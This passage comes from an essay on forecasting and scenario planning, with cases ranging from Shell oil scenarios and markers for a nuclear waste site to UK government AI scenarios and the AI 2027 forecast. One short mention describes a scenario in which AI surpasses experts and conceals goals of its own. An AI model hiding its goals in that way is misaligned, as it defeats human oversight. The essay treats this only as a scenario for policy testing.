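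The score depends on how the judges read the forecasts. One item on the list combined a substantial increase in life expectancy, the postponement of ageing and "limited rejuvenation". Life expectancy did rise, so a lenient judge could count this as a success, while a strict one would count it as a failure because nobody has been rejuvenated. Suppose that 40 forecasts out of 100 are plainly right, 35 plainly wrong and 25 mixed. A strict panel would report 40 percent and a lenient one 65 percent. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making foundation that reviewed Albright's scoring, considered the method reasonable enough that repeating the exercise would add little.

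Even by a lenient score, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They called all 100 innovations very likely. If they meant a probability of about 90 percent, around 90 should have happened, but they gave no number, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident they were.

Military forecasts appear to have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, examined forecasts for 2020 that several authors made in the 1990s, and found their accuracy "respectably high". Armed forces develop equipment slowly and pay for much of the research themselves, so some of these forecasts may have come true because the forecasters' own institutions worked towards them, much as chip makers used Moore's law as a target.

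There are also reasons to discount the result. The study appeared two years before the forecasts' target date, so Kott and Perconti had to judge some technologies that were still in development. A judge who counts a prototype as success will report a higher score than one who expects equipment in regular use. Some forecasts, such as that soldiers will have better sensors, are also almost certain to come true. Kott and Perconti note that assessments by different groups are hard to compare when their methods differ, so their result does not show that military forecasters were better than Kahn and Wiener.

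### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasting tournaments remove most of the vagueness from predictions by asking for probabilities on questions with fixed dates and criteria. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

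Both groups underestimated AI. Several questions were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests by mid-2025, and another was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
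|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. The forecasters expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they were not cautious about all technology.

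A lenient judge could do little to change these results, because test scores are numbers. But the four mistakes are related. Better language models raised all the scores together, so someone who misjudged the models would get all four forecasts wrong. The tests are also imperfect measures of ability. Their questions were public, so some may have been in a model's training data, and scores cannot rise above 100 percent however much the models improve. Even an accurate forecast of an AI's MMLU score told a designer little about what AI would be able to do in an office.

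AI has since gone well beyond school mathematics. Anthropic reports that by July 2026, researchers had used Google's Gemini to solve several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT had settled the unit distance conjecture, a difficult geometry problem, and that Claude had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The cryptographers at CIRG mention new attacks that build on that result.

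These advances also affect how designers calculate key lengths. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that new cryptographic ideas would arrive at about the pace of 1970 to 1999, when people had to think of them all. According to Anthropic, language models went in one year from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The record of AI discoveries is too short to estimate a new rate for the formula. A designer can follow Lenstra and Verheul's approach to elliptic curves by calculating one key size for the old rate and another for a much faster one, and then work out what extra resources the longer key would need.

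## How scenarios are built and used in design

A designer who calculates one key length for slow progress in cryptography and another for fast progress has in effect planned for two scenarios. Scenarios are most useful when there is no measured trend to extend, such as when a firm wants to know how people will use its product in 15 years. A team writes several scenarios and checks each possible design against all of them.

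### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn, whose 1967 list of innovations proved uneven, worked in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. There he wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what might follow. He called these accounts "scenarios", a word he borrowed from the film industry. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so he had no past cases to study. He thought that planners who found the subject too horrible to imagine would prepare for it badly.

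Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, took up the method around 1970. In two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, he recalled that his team's first scenarios had been of little use. They combined the obvious uncertainties, such as a high or low oil price, and showed managers only that the future was uncertain, which they already knew.

Wack then looked for unavoidable developments whose effects had not yet arrived. He compared them to heavy monsoon rain over the upper Ganges, which lets people predict floods downstream days ahead. Demand for oil was rising fast, while some producing countries were earning more than they could spend and so had good reason to leave oil in the ground. In 1972 his team warned of a sharp rise in the oil price, which came in late 1973.

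Wack thought that managers who had spent their careers in a growing industry with cheap oil would explain away a bare warning. He wanted to change their mental picture of the business, which he called their "microcosm". His team therefore also worked out that the familiar world could continue only if three miracles happened at once: large new oil finds, producers willing to pump as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Wack hoped this would stop managers from treating the familiar future as the safe assumption.

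Designers have a microcosm too, such as the office life that Weiser gave Sal.

### A lock for fifteen years

Many planners now learn a version of the method that comes largely from Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell and described it in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). It starts from a decision, because a topic as broad as "the future of housing" gives planners no basis for leaving anything out.

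Suppose a company makes front-door locks for apartment buildings, and each lock stays on its door for about 15 years. The company has three designs. One opens only from a phone, and one has a keypad. The third has a phone reader that plugs into a socket, so the owner can later swap it for one that reads whatever people carry by then. It costs $40 more than the others.

The team next lists the driving forces, meaning anything that could change how people use the door: ageing, home deliveries, short-term letting, the price of steel, the devices people carry. It ranks these by how much they matter to the decision and how uncertain they are. Ageing matters but is predictable, because everyone who will be 80 in 15 years is 65 today, so it goes into every story, like the rain in Wack's example. The price of steel is uncertain, but it affects all three designs alike, so the team drops it. The two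 highest-ranked uncertainties are whether nearly everyone will still carry a phone, and whether the people at the door will be mostly residents or will include many strangers, such as couriers and carers.

The two uncertainties have two outcomes each, which makes four combinations, and the team writes a short story for each combination. Each story must be internally consistent, so if couriers walk in all day and nobody worries about burglary, the team has to explain why. The team then tests every design in every story.

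| Story | Phone-only lock | Keypad | Replaceable reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones everywhere, mostly residents | Works | Works | Works, but nobody needs the socket |
| Phones everywhere, many strangers | Works, since residents can send a courier a temporary pass | Fails, because the code spreads | Works |
| Mixed devices, mostly residents | Fails for people without phones | Works | Works with a new reader |
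| Mixed devices, many strangers | Fails | Fails | Works with a new reader |

Each of the cheaper designs fails on one of the uncertainties. The table might also prompt a fourth design, a keypad whose codes expire after one use. Because ageing is part of every scenario, the team would then have to ask how an 85-year-old resident gets a new code to a courier.

Finally, the team picks early signs that one scenario is becoming more likely than the others. It could count the tenants who ask for an alternative to the phone app, or the courier firms that ask landlords for access. These counts help only if the company decides in advance what number would make it act and can still change the next batch of locks.

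Using only two uncertainties makes the grid easy to draw but leaves out other possibilities. For example, none of the four stories includes the lock company going bankrupt and switching off the server that the phone app depends on. As with the shortened fault trees, a tidy chart can make people forget what is missing.

### Plausible and probable

Scenario writers usually ask that each story be plausible, meaning that an informed reader can follow a believable route to it from the present and finds no parts that could not exist together. A plausible story can still be improbable. Adding detail often makes a story easier to believe, but it also makes the story less probable. If a story has six independent details, each with an even chance of coming true, the chance that all six do is 1 in 64.

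Many scenario writers refuse to assign probabilities, partly because managers who hear that a scenario has a 60 percent chance tend to plan for it and forget the rest, a habit Wack was trying to break. Another reason is that nobody has a sound basis for the numbers. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes this view and excludes estimates of likelihood on the grounds that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Its scenarios also overlap, since the real future may combine parts of several, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent.

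Climate scientists have disagreed about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the next year that policymakers would then make their own guesses, which would be worse than the experts'. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what people choose to do, so probabilities of the kind natural scientists use would mislead.

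Schneider's objection applies to the lock. The table shows that the replaceable reader works in every story, but not whether that is worth $40. Suppose that replacing an unsuitable lock costs $300 and a new reader for the socket costs $60. Let *p* be the chance that people stop relying on phones. The expected extra cost of the phone-only lock is then 300*p*, and that of the lock with a socket is 40 + 60*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one sixth, or about 17 percent. The company only has to judge whether *p* is above or below 17 percent, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

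Some decision rules, such as minimax regret, do not use probabilities. Minimax regret measures how much worse each design does in each story than the best design for that story, then picks the design whose largest shortfall is smallest. Of these two locks, the one with the socket wastes $40 if phones last. If they do not, the phone-only lock costs $300, against $100 for the socket and its new reader, a shortfall of $200. The rule therefore favours the socket, and would do so even if the chance of phones disappearing were one in a thousand, because it counts every story included in the set, however unlikely.

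Choosing a set of scenarios is already a crude weighting, because any scenario left out gets no weight at all. It seems best to leave out probabilities while people are writing the scenarios, since probabilities would narrow what they imagine, and to introduce rough ones when somebody has to choose between designs.

### Ten thousand years in New Mexico

The planners of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico used both stories and probabilities. The plant stores waste from making nuclear weapons, contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, in a salt bed about 655 metres underground. A 1985 US Environmental Protection Agency rule limited how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years and required the most permanent markers practicable. Calculations suggested that undisturbed waste would stay in place for 50,000 years. The main danger was that somebody would drill or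 dig into it without knowing it was there, so the safety of the design depended on who would live in the area and what they would be looking for.

*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how Sandia National Laboratories tried to estimate how likely people were to intrude on the site inadvertently. In 1990 Sandia recruited 16 experts from fields such as law, physics, climatology and futures research, and divided them into four teams named after the places where they lived. The experts toured the site, studied the problem for about two months and returned to give their probabilities.

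Each team chose its own driving forces. The Southwest team asked who would govern the area and whether technology would advance, decline, or collapse and recover. The Washington A team built its futures around world demand for natural resources. Washington B considered every combination of wealth and technology, government control, climate and resource prices, as in the lock company's grid but with more axes. The Boston team started with the ways someone could breach the store, such as boring or explosions, and worked backwards to the activities that would cause them and the societies likely to carry out those activities.

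Most of the experts expected technology to become more advanced, and the three teams that estimated the probability put it at just over 70 percent on average. They had little faith in governments. The Southwest team put the chance that the United States would control the site for the whole period at one in a thousand. The teams also estimated the chance of at least one intrusion.

| Team | Cause of intrusion | Probability over 10,000 years |
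|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Boston | Archaeology | 3.2% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Finding and extracting resources | 20.2% |
| Washington A | Tunnelling and other machines | 15.8% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |
| Washington B | Archaeology and science | 3.0% |

Hora and colleagues chose not to combine the teams' figures, because the teams had defined intrusion differently. They were also wary of the estimates that three members of the Boston team gave, by letter and without reasons, of how often people would drill wells there to dispose of liquid waste. Those estimates imply chances of 1.1, 29 and 82.3 percent that such a well would hit the store.

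The Boston team's oil and gas figure depends heavily on its belief that such drilling would last only about 300 years after guards left the site. The team's estimates averaged 28.67 boreholes per square mile per 10,000 years, which gives 0.86 boreholes per square mile over 300 years. The store covers 0.2 square miles and waste lies under 22 percent of that, so the expected number of holes through waste is 0.86 × 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.038. If drillers choose their spots at random, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − e^(−0.038), or 3.7 percent.

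The regulator's guidance allowed analysts to assume no more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. At that rate about 3.4 holes would go through waste, some 90 times the Boston figure. Most of the difference comes from the team's forecast that the oil would run out or people would stop wanting it. Neill, in *Non-Conservative Assumptions in the 1992 Performance Assessment*, argued that Sandia had elicited the intrusion probabilities improperly and had therefore underestimated the radioactive releases. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency told the project to assume that society would stay as it was and to use the region's drilling rate from the previous 100 years. This replaced the experts' scenarios with a projection that is easier to check but hardly credible as a forecast for the next 10,000 years.

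### What the stories did for the markers

The Boston team also wrote ten short stories, which it called "point" scenarios, to stretch the imagination of the people who would design the markers. In one, New Mexico leaves the United States and joins Mexico in the 21st century, and the records disappear. Local people remember only that the Americans sank a fortune into the ground near Carlsbad. Treasure hunters find the markers, think the warnings are a trick to scare off thieves, and dig. In another, thieves have taken the stone monoliths to decorate the homes of the rich, and engineers boring a tunnel from Houston to Los Angeles pass close to the waste without seeing a marker. In a third, set in 2991, people have talked to computers for so long that nobody can read. In the only story that ends well, a museum and a cartoon character called Nickey Nuke keep the memory of the site alive.

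The team rated the likelihood of each story's steps in words. It called New Mexico's secession very unlikely to impossible, but gave a "middling" chance that people would forget the site in one way or another. The ratings applied to the general situation, not the details. This is a good way to avoid the problem that any detailed story is improbable, and designers could use it for ordinary products.

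*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes the next stage. Thirteen specialists, among them an artist, a linguist, an astronomer and several anthropologists, formed two teams in November 1991. They received each futures team's report and questioned one of its members. The futures work led them to assume that the markers' readers might belong to a culture not descended from their own. They also had to plan for people who would vandalise the markers or carry off pieces.

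Trauth's summary of the same report lists the specialists' principles, which include using several kinds of marker, conveying the message in language, pictures and scientific diagrams, and building with materials that have little recycling value. Such materials would make the markers less attractive to the thieves in the tunnel story, and the pictures might help people who cannot read. The specialists might have reached the same conclusions without the stories, since archaeologists know that people reuse old stone. Two of the four futures teams had suggested considering no markers at all, because a monument might attract curious people. The marker specialists rejected this and made marking the site their first principle.

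They also estimated how likely the markers were to survive and how likely different intruders, such as water drillers and archaeologists, were to understand them. *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* explains that Sandia combined these judgments with those about future societies to calculate an intrusion rate that changes over time. For example, if markers had a 70 percent chance of surviving to a given date and an 80 percent chance of deterring whoever found them, they would prevent 56 percent of the intrusions expected then.

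The calculation left out some of the stories, including three in which people read the warning and did not believe it. The marker teams did not estimate how likely readers were to heed a message they had understood, because the rule concerned only accidental intrusion. One team said its job was done once the reader understood.

### Five futures for artificial intelligence

Sandia estimated probabilities over 10,000 years because its regulator wanted to know how likely a release was. The Government Office for Science published AI scenarios in June 2026 so that British officials could test policies against them. It had no such requirement and chose not to give probabilities, although the scenarios looked only four years ahead, to 2030.

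For an earlier set of scenarios, begun in 2023, the office and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. A low score is not necessarily bad, and even a 1 for capability means AI well beyond that of mid-2026.

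| Scenario | Capability | Spread of leading AI among firms and countries | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows and people restrict what AI may do. In Open Frontier, AI is equally modest, but anyone can download it, including criminals. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI and differ mainly in whether it helps office workers or replaces them. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at almost everything and conceals goals of its own.

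The five scenarios cover only a few of the possible combinations of the six uncertainties. The only scenario with the fastest progress also has the worst security and the least cooperation, so officials cannot use the set to test a policy for a world in which AI surpasses experts and reliably follows instructions. A full grid of combinations would have included that scenario. The scenarios also go out of date quickly. The office published the earlier set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later with entirely rewritten scenarios, because AI and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023.

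The office suggests that officials ask what would help or hinder a policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. Actions that work in several scenarios are the obvious ones to take first. The office left British government policy out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its plans for the health service. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two scenarios with slow progress, because it assumed from the start that AI would be highly capable. Testing a plan against the most demanding futures is reasonable, but a health service can also waste money by preparing for AI that arrives late, and tests against only the three remaining scenarios cannot reveal that mistake. The department in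 effect gave slow progress a weight of zero, and colleagues could have challenged that judgment more easily if the department had written it down as a number.

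## Whether scenarios improve judgment

Supporters of scenario planning say it may help planners consider more possibilities, form better-calibrated beliefs and make better decisions. Beliefs are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the planners' probabilities imply. A team can gain one of these benefits without the others. For example, the lock company's designers might consider a future without phones for the first time, but greatly overrate its chance and choose the wrong lock as a result.

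By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenarios. Yet Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), reviewing the evidence in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgment, all with students. Two measured confidence and got opposite results. MBA students who had used scenarios gave wider ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as market share, while psychology undergraduates became surer of their forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate. In the third, students who used scenarios were less swayed by the wording of a problem and rated their own decisions more highly. A separate field study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, but successful companies may have more money to spend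 on planning.

### Freight experts in four futures

Phadnis and colleagues ran field experiments in three planning workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The agencies invited people who advised on such decisions for a living and knew the region's freight, including heads of haulage firms, transport executives from large companies and government planners. The researchers had written four scenarios by the usual method of crossing uncertainties.

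A few days before each workshop, the experts answered a questionnaire about the agency's options. In the first two workshops, it asked whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed what it would mean for the region. Each expert then voted with poker chips, dividing 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future and vetoing one to three as wasteful. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted and answered the questions a third time.

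In the second workshop, at an ocean port, the experts changed 288 of 404 judgments after working with a single scenario. When their group had voted an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments were more favourable, compared with 47 percent across all investments. When the group had voted it wasteful, 69 percent were less favourable, compared with 53 percent across all investments. The first workshop, at a state transport department, gave similar results. In both, experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed only about 36 percent of their judgments.

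The experts had therefore moved towards the scenario they were randomly assigned, even though the questionnaire asked what the agency should actually do and the assignment made no scenario likelier than another. This is a good reason not to give a manager only one scenario. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because each expert's own vote helped decide whether an investment counted as useful. An expert who had come to like a new rail line would both rate it as useful and recommend it.

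Seeing all the scenarios did not make the experts less confident overall. Average confidence at the port was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 afterwards, where 1 is certainty, although 70 percent of individual judgments had changed. Phadnis and colleagues concluded that scenarios may not correct overconfidence. Nobody can yet tell whether these experts were overconfident to begin with, because the investments have to serve the region for 30 years.

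The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings.

| Way of investing | Before the workshop | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| Second option | 15.1% | 15.4% |
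| Third option | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| Set money aside for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

This is the most useful finding for designers, because the replaceable reader on the lock is the same kind of flexible option. But the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so there was no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts could also see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible. The statistical tests treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

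Half the answers still favoured the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American roads and railways were in too poor a state to wait. Flexibility also usually costs something, like the $40 for the socket in the lock. The workshop did not test whether it was worth the price, so it is unclear whether the experts who moved to flexible options were right to do so.

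### Forty-five minutes of training

Researchers can measure the accuracy of forecasts when the outcomes are known within months. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, in which volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. In its first year, the researchers randomly assigned almost 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

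Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence.

The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5.

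| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
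| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

These are average scores for forecasts made in the first, middle and last weeks of each question. Over the whole year, scenario training made people more accurate than no training did, and probability training helped more. The gains were small. On a question with two outcomes, a person scores 0.44 by giving 53 percent to the outcome that happens and 0.41 by giving it 55 percent.

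Scenario training helped mainly in the first week. By the middle of the period a question was open, people who had received it were hardly more accurate than people with no training. This may be because considering more possible outcomes helps most before the news has ruled some of them out. In the second year, the researchers kept only the probability training.

The tournament was a hard test for scenarios. Each question already listed its possible outcomes, so forecasters could not improve their scores by thinking of others. Questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average. The trainees worked through a short lesson, whereas Wack's managers spent much longer on stories about their own business. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that scenario training included checking that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 percent, so part of it was training in probability.

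By the last week, teamwork had helped untrained people more than either course had helped people working alone. Untrained individuals scored 0.31 and untrained team members 0.22 (lower is better). Scenario workshops also have people compare reasons, so some of the benefit planners attribute to the scenarios may come from the discussion.

### When the probabilities add up to more than one

The trainers warned about totals above 100 percent because experts make this mistake. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of Mellers's co-authors, described it in chapter 7 of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, Tetlock had asked specialists to forecast political and economic events. *Expert Political Judgment* explains that the specialists barely did better than someone who gave each of three outcomes an equal chance. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and can see the case for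 different outcomes, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea.

Tetlock also asked specialists to work through scenarios, such as ones about whether Canada would stay united. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to outcomes that could not happen together added up to more than 100%. The foxes were particularly prone to this, and CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists it in a summary of the book as the danger of being open-minded. People who find each story plausible raise its probability and forget to lower the others. Similarly, participants in the fault tree experiment attributed more failures to a branch when it was split into two.

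People often judge a scenario that includes an event and its cause to be more likely than the event alone, although it can never be more probable. This mistake is known as the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations, and the second group gave the higher probability.

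Suppose the lock company's team writes a story in which a scandal over tracking makes people give up their phones. The team thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a scandal in the next 15 years. If it happens, there is a 40 percent chance that people will stop relying on phones. If it does not, there is a 10 percent chance that they will stop for some other reason.

| Future | Calculation | Probability |
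|---|---|---|
| Scandal, and people stop relying on phones | 0.10 × 0.40 | 4% |
| No scandal, and people stop anyway | 0.90 × 0.10 | 9% |
| People stop relying on phones, for any reason | 0.04 + 0.09 | 13% |

The story is less than a third as probable as its ending. It can seem more probable than the ending because the scandal explains why anyone would give up a phone, and a reader absorbed in the story may remember the 40 percent and forget that the scandal is unlikely.

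If the chance that phones won't last is 13 percent, the phone-only lock is the better choice, because the socket is worth its price only above about 17 percent. Suppose writing the story raises the team's estimate of that chance to 25 percent, but the team still puts the chance that phones will last at 87 percent. The two figures add up to 112 percent. Dividing both by 1.12 brings the total back to 100 percent but lowers the estimate only to 22 percent, so the company still makes the wrong choice and buys the socket.

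Some increase would have been justified. A team that had never thought of a scandal would have put the chance at 10 percent, so the story should raise its estimate to 13 percent. Scenarios can therefore correct the neglect of missing causes seen in the fault tree experiment, but they can also raise estimates too far. A team can limit this second problem by estimating the probability of the outcome alone before reading any stories about it, and then estimating the chance of each step in each story.

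### A scenario with dates and numbers

Most scenarios are too vague to score for accuracy. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, is an exception. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over writing software and then AI research, and reach superintelligence within 2027. The story has two endings, depending on whether people slow the race down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so they meant the scenario as a forecast.

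The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be able to order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet but would not be widely used, and that more capable coding agents would be expensive and often unreliable. It also gave figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. Early the following year, the group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario.

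The average combines very different results. On a test of fixing real software faults, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, but found that the leading company was closer to zero to two months ahead of its rivals than the three to nine they had predicted.

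The average also depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged the categories instead. In August 2026, their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate for *AI 2027* to roughly 70 to 90 percent. It dropped some of the older predictions, including the 2025 test scores, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. The update called the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. That section had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together, which apparently had not happened.

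METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that these figures put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the 2025 story. Their own mathematical model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent, even on its most aggressive settings. On this measure, the story was a better guide than the model. The team now expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

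Outsiders have scored the story too. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) followed 53 predictions and, a year after publication, counted 27 (51 percent) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or too early to test. Without those 22, the score is 27 out of 31, or 87 percent.

Critics have objected to the reasoning behind AI 2027's dates and to their presentation. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, attacked the calculations behind the timeline. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some corrections and paid a $500 bounty, but kept their main conclusion. *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called the story vivid and compared its style to a thriller. Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argued that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, and do not show that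 AI which excels at research will soon surpass experts in everything else. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration.

It is harder to say what score the authors should have expected. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for the event, but their median dates, by which they gave it even odds of having happened, were later. If they had given 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and smaller shares to many later years, 2027 would have been the most likely year even though the event would probably happen in another one. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which gives about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. By that standard, events moving at 65 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace would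 not count as a failure.

Many readers missed this distinction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the story explaining it. The title named a year and the story gave events month by month, and such detail makes a possible future seem more likely than its authors think it is. Still, erring toward slower progress would have served readers worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the general public and most AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

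The specific predictions also let the authors learn from their mistakes. They write a detailed course of events, wait, check whether the world is following it, and adjust the timing if it is. The risk is that a wrong scenario can always be defended as one that is unfolding more slowly than predicted. The authors reduce this risk by saying separately where events have taken another direction, as they did with China. Anyone who uses a scenario this way needs to decide beforehand which events would count against it.

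### Whether experiments can settle the question

*AI 2027* shows how well one group of authors did. Testing whether scenarios improve judgment in general requires comparing people who used them with people who did not, and some management researchers doubt that experiments can do this. In 1977 the management scholar Henry Mintzberg objected that laboratories remove the complexity that determines how organisations behave. The same objection can be raised about scenario planning, because it takes place over a long time, in groups of people who know the company.

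Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, think the objection does not rule out experiments. They compare scenario planning to the combination of drugs and social support that doctors use to treat a disease with several causes. Researchers can test each treatment alone and then the combination, even if the combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects. Case studies can show how a scenario exercise changes a company, and experiments can show whether a particular step has an effect. There are at least 23 ways to build scenarios, and researchers have tested few of them.

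Their main example is the conjunction fallacy. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, who ran the experiment with the MBA students, proposed that scenarios work because detailed stories make unfamiliar outcomes seem more probable. One mistake would then correct another, because the extra weight on unusual outcomes widens ranges that were too narrow. Phadnis and colleagues' experts also worked with detailed stories, but their confidence did not fall. Derbyshire and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's and did not find the effect either. They doubt that scenario planning works this way, though people can still overrate detailed stories.

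Derbyshire and colleagues are less convincing about failed experiments in general. They argue that an effect may appear in one setting and not in another, so a different result in a new setting does not refute an earlier finding. By that argument alone, no result could count against scenario planning. They partly answer this objection by saying that a real effect should appear more often than not, but researchers would then need many experiments to conclude anything, and so far they have only a handful.

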